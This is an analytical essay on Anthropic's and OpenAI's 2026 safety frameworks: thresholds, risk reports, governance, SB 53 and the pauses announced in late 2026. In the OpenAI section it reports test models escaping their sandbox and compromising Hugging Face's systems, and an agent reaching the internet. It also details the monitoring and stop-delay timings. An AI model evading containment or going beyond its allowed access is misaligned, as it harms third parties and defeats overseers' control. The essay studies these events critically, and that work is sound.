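Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In its introduction, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but the danger to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

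Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendations. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For the more extreme danger of AI that could automate AI research, its plans differ from its recommendations and its commitments are less firm. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably take security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research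 projects on security, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on the results.

The rewrite also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to avoid weakening them just because it can't reach them. According to its archive page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of finding at least as many serious jailbreaks through its own red-teaming as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty found together. The deadline was 1 January 2027. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October.

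That goal was specific and difficult, and Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of reaching it. Another goal was only to launch some security research projects, which it had done by April. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met both goals, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme once graded their own progress.

Risk reports, due every three to six months, are the more substantial addition. Anthropic must describe in them the threats it considered, its evidence, its safeguards and its reasons for believing that the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The part on misaligned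 models resembles a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Outsiders must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their comments. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

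An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it will delay for as long as it takes to match them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

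The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case. It is also weaker than the threat of retaliation in the repeated two-company game. In that game both companies start out careful, whereas Anthropic has to match its competitors only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they are. If every company adopted the same appendix, each could wait for the others to be careful first.

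### Was a promise broken?

The charge against Anthropic is that it weakened an earlier promise. In the changelog for version 2.0 of the policy, the company affirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 makes that commitment only if competitors' conduct meets the conditions in its appendix.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the new policy on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He accepted that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might relax its rules if other developers did not follow similar ones. He also thought some of the old requirements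 were distorting the company's safety work.

The old exceptions were narrower than this defence suggests. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In version 3.0, Anthropic did not say that a rival had done this, and wrote that the situation it wanted to prepare for "has not yet arisen".

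Anthropic's policy allowed it to make changes with its board's approval, so it didn't break the policy's rules. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company will keep it when pausing is expensive. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Critics are right that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as keeping it was likely to become expensive.

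The best argument for the rewrite is that it makes honesty easier. A company that has to stop when a test reveals danger has a reason to choose tests that won't reveal it, or to read unclear results generously. Anthropic had itself complained that its judgements about the research threshold were more subjective than it would like. Under version 3.0, it promises to admit when a model is dangerous, and it can do so without having to stop the work. The drawback is that an admission now has few automatic consequences.

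The collective action argument is weaker than it looks. RogerDearnaley gave a numerical version of it in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks that advanced AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. But every leading company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The calculation also assumes that a pause would only hand the lead to a rival, whereas a public pause might persuade others to slow down or governments to act.

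Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long relied on this kind of influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them.

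Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in, which could mislead the other companies about what recruits value. A larger difficulty for Anthropic is that if good examples spread this well, bad ones probably do too, so a leading company that abandons a promise to pause makes it easier for its rivals to do the same.

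### Who can enforce the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the main person in charge of the policy at Anthropic. The officer approves decisions on training and release, interprets the policy, and handles reports that someone has broken it. The officer and the chief executive approve each risk report and decide whether work goes ahead, then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. This requirement is a useful check because that argument is the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use.

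Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board gets a summary every quarter, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

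The quality of these reports depends on what staff know. Version 3.0 gave all employees with regular clearance access to the full risk reports, partly so that they could object if the public version was misleading. Version 3.4 reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, with the rest seeing a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That may well be true, but it leaves fewer employees able to object if the public version misrepresents the most sensitive material.

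The Trust is the only one of these checks designed to be independent of both management and investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic set up the Trust with a special class of shares that carries the right to elect some of the company's directors, rising in stages to a majority. That majority could replace the chief executive, so the Trust has indirect power over everything in the policy.

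The Trust's direct powers are more modest. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, it can request an outside review of any risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The power to request reviews matters because the Trust can use it even if management hasn't decided that a model is highly capable. But the Trust can't veto changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose and the board approves after consulting the Trust.

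Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing in November 2026 made the limits of the Trust clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration documents that the founders would largely run the company through a special share of their own, Class F. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would take control only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. At present, it can make it harder for the founders to hide a risk but probably can't stop them from taking one.

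### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic had more trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research than any other. If AI speeds up AI development, every other danger may arrive sooner, before anyone has prepared for it. But "speeds up" can mean many things, and Anthropic revised its definition repeatedly.

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
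| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically accelerates scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but clearly referring to the pace of AI progress and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due largely to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

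(Version 3.3, in May 2026, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.)

Doubling the pace is a high bar. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the pace means making two years of such gains in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast might not achieve that, because the supply of chips, among other things, may hold them back.

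In version 3.4 Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but the overall pace stayed constant because progress from other sources had slowed. The company argued that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway process. The revision took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that an external evaluator later examined.

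That evaluator was METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October. They reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

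The twofold speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also overstate progress on messier work. Readers can't do much to resolve this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster.

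METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

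The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have led readers to believe that the company was comfortably below its threshold when Anthropic thought it might be above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Outside review worked well here because METR could see something the public could not and was free to disclose it.

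Both METR documents appeared on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

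METR's findings may have prompted the declaration, but an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The stock market listing gave the company a separate reason to be frank, because companies that mislead investors in a US prospectus can face lawsuits. Overstating safety in a voluntary report mainly risks a company's reputation.

Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI development would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to hold back until it had them. Under version 3.4, the declaration triggered stricter rules on outside review but created no general duty to stop. The appendix on competitors didn't clearly require a delay either, because the leading US companies were too close together for Anthropic to be sure of its lead.

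### The steps of 30 November

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. By late November, people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

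The second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for a US law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Amodei also announced several things that Anthropic was already doing or about to do.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Amodei said that no security incident had led to the delay and that it could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

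Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse, which were "not yet at the standard" it wanted. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had indefinitely reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

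Finally, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

These measures followed months of criticism. Prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, at least one employee had resigned over safety, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The company had told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. The training delay shows that Anthropic was willing to take at least some action alone. However, the delay was less risky because OpenAI had already paused some of its own training that autumn.

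Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or judged that a six-week delay would do little harm. They may also have been responding to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, since models that powerful could make the company look like a good investment for reasons unrelated to safety. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the rise weakens the claim that shareholders will always penalise a delay.

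### How much difference the delay makes

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. The group thinks it is a slight underestimate.

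Delaying one training run by six weeks slows progress towards dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks, because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can spend the time on better algorithms, and they can use its chips to run experiments or improve models that have already finished pretraining. The delayed run will then benefit from what they learned in the meantime.

If the estimate is roughly right, the delay is also a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic can't lose much of its long-term lead through a delay that barely slows its research, although it may lose sales if its next product arrives late. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether the pause might just be a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were passing off a normal gap as a pause. The embedded evaluators are better placed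 to answer this, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

However, the estimate measures only time, and Anthropic said it would use the time for security and alignment. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal before it trains a more dangerous model, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives only a few days later. Good security also protects the company's most valuable asset from competitors, so this part of the delay required less altruism.

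Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the training delay, because it applies again with each new model and holds up the research directly. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement, would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These medians come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty.

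The AI Futures Project would consider any of these delays far too short. It thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China, and it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for that agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of careful work is enough to solve it, delays of weeks matter and Anthropic's steps are a fair start.

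The steps also depend on Anthropic remaining willing to take them. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's roadmap includes a policy proposal on the pace of development, due in the same month as the postponed training run. But version 3.4 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. That version contains neither the 14-day wait nor the higher standard for training, so an employee who saw the company ignore either could not yet report it as a breach of the policy.

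## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy. Like Anthropic, OpenAI set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the framework and thereby breaking a California law. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

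### What the framework tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to harm on that scale. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of danger.

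| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
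| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High model needs safeguards before release and good security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If OpenAI has not specified those safeguards, it has to halt further development until it does.

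OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024, progress would reach Anthropic's threshold by doubling in speed, to ten weeks per generation, but would reach OpenAI's only at four weeks.

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order slower work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. It then writes a report, similar to a safety case, on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this, and how well they work.

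The 2025 version also narrowed what OpenAI tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It moved "long-range autonomy" (a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) to a list of topics for further research. That move became important in the dispute of February 2026.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

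Caputo criticized the earlier arrangement because the board depended on the chief executive's appointees. That criticism applies at least as strongly to this one. OpenAI's leadership appoints and reappoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the 2025 version doesn't require it to consult the board. A member who opposes a lucrative release could therefore be off the group within months.

Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. A chief executive who overrules the group can therefore expect some staff to find out. Outsiders have less information, because OpenAI commits to independent testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

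### When a rival is careless

The 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in one of the three areas if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

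In the two-company example, a company that keeps its checks while its rival skips them earns 6, and would earn 7 if it skipped them too. Because the clause requires OpenAI to remain more careful than its rival, it lets OpenAI recover less than 1 point. If the harm to its reputation from the public admission would outweigh that gain, OpenAI does better to keep its safeguards unchanged.

The clause could also deter a rival from being careless. A careless rival earns 12 a round while OpenAI keeps all its checks and 7 if OpenAI drops them all. Suppose the rival's profit falls in proportion to the checks OpenAI drops. If OpenAI drops half, the rival earns 9.5 a round, compared with 10 if both companies had stayed careful. The rival therefore gains 2 in the first round and loses only 0.5 in each later one. It will stay careful only if it values next round's profit at least 80 per cent as much as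 this round's, compared with 40 per cent if OpenAI would drop all its checks. If OpenAI would drop less than 40 per cent of its checks, the rival earns more in every round by being careless and has no reason to stay careful.

The conditions thus make the clause safer to use but less effective as a threat. The condition about overall risk is also less strict than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available without protections, a second may add little to the danger. OpenAI can therefore justify relaxing its own protections further when its rival is more reckless. Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each would have to stay more careful than the other, but the least careful developer could still lower the standard for all the others.

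Still, OpenAI's clause has a better default than Anthropic's appendix on competitors. Companies seldom know exactly how well their rivals protect their models. When they don't know, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic has no duty to delay.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it faced its first serious accusation of breaking the framework. It argued about the wording instead.

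On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), the model was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, so a delay would have been expensive. For a model at this level, the framework required security controls, safeguards against misuse before an external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI. Misalignment here means that the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

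The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards for the High level, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said it had no robust way to measure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

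OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework. OpenAI writes there that a model with High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get past the company's sandboxing or monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. But this phrase is in the description of the danger, and the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition.

An appendix also weakens OpenAI's defence. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, and one is to show through tests that the model can't act autonomously. Autonomy therefore matters, but OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it, which a company can't do without a reliable test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and tools, which makes it harder to assume that the model lacks autonomy.

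The Midas Project therefore reads the text more convincingly. Whether OpenAI broke the rule is less certain, because the rule applied to large-scale internal use, and outsiders can't easily see how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Before 2026, the only penalty for a company that broke its framework was embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed this for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework.

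A company covered by SB 53 therefore breaks the law if it ignores a promise in its published framework, so the dispute over a few words in OpenAI's table mattered. Fortune reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines and that the case might become the law's first test.

Only California's attorney general can seek these penalties, so the Midas Project could not sue. Its complaint doesn't seem to have led to a fine or a court ruling. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships, and OpenAI's interpretation prevailed by default. Even a successful case might not have deterred the company much. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher reports that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

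The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets California and European Union requirements, and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic had published a separate document shortly before SB 53 took effect, and Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. A company with two documents can argue that only the thinner one is legally binding, though there is also an innocent reason to separate them, since the two laws define risks in their own terms.

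The legal document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is also narrower in scope. It mainly covers models the company has released. It also covers models used only inside the company when the danger is that a model gets around the controls on it, and this exception soon looked more important than the coverage of released models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

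The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises OpenAI's 26 August account of the incident, which the company called a "warning shot". Most of the activity came from a research model, similar in size to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. On 4 July an internal service that the agents had been using became unstable and stopped, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own reports.

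The harm was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but it fell partly on a company that had no say in the test and gained nothing from it. Customers would not have demanded protection against this, because the model was not for sale.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This is a weakness of any system of capability thresholds, because a company chooses its precautions according to how dangerous it thinks a model is and will take too few if it underestimates the model.

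Testing was also part of the hazard. The framework calls for tests on models that rarely refuse, which makes sense for measuring their abilities but leaves the tester more dependent on containment. In July, a model with strong hacking skills got past its sandbox, a danger close to the one in the passage that OpenAI had relied on in the Codex dispute. The models were different, so stricter safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. But safeguards against misalignment turned out to matter inside the company, even for a model that no customer would ever use.

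### Astra and the August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

Weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

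The framework had been stricter, calling for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a model it can't rule out as Critical is not yet Critical, or that its new controls were the required specification, but it was again the only judge of whether it had followed its own rule. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

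OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the broader slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems.

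OpenAI introduced new monitoring at the same time. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol. The rule would probably have covered the model that escaped in July.

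The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it a little because the increase does not apply to the rest of OpenAI's computing. It is still a large, continuing demand on a company short of chips. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research from the tighter security.

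OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days earlier, Anthropic had pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "blinked first". OpenAI appeared to have accepted the position that earns 6 in the two-company example, where one company is careful and its rival does not slow down.

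However, the break-in had changed OpenAI's incentives. The agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so better containment protected the company as well as outsiders. A second break-in could also have been very costly to a company preparing for a stock market listing. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar motive to prevent explosions at their own plants, and their programme seems to have worked for that purpose.

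### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the formal response began only after an internal service failed.

Staff responded more slowly, stopping the task after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for clearing its most serious alerts, though it isn't clear whether this alert was one of them. After stopping the task, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers of its systems.

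This second pause is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than the August one. OpenAI had far less public damage to repair, yet it stopped its most valuable work for 11 days over a small breach that its own monitoring had caught. The timing still suggests that OpenAI was responding to the July incident. It had just learned from that incident, rather than from its framework or any law, how much a contained model could do once it got out.

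During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The company offered early guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Requiring developers to write down their evidence is useful even if the evidence is incomplete, since it gives staff something definite to challenge. But it protects much less than a rule that a run can't continue until the safety case succeeds.

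### From training to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought these changes together. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

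The main protections change from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains:

- In research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow its reasoning.
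- In external deployment, OpenAI adds more evaluations, investigates misuse after the fact, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

The review before internal deployment fills the gap that the Codex dispute exposed. OpenAI now tests every frontier model for misalignment before staff can use it outside isolation, even if the company can't measure the model's long-range autonomy. In February, OpenAI had argued that it wasn't required to apply such safeguards to one model, but by November it had adopted similar ones for all its frontier models.

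OpenAI also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The stop takes effect in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in a program. The models' output also stops if the system fails.

A 35-second delay matters more with a large team of agents than with one. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem, and a group that size does about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds. The delay comes from the way the system stores permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

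A fast switch also wouldn't have helped much on 20 September, because most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop. OpenAI has separately addressed this by making the system stop the job automatically and alert the security team if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet. Staff no longer have to make a decision that they might get wrong when tired or busy, or that a researcher with a deadline might postpone.

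Reviews between stages still involve such judgements. The Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI also promises to investigate any failure of a safeguard, even one that did no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. If staff disagree about whether to disclose it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The chief executive appoints the group's members.

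### The board's power to stop a release

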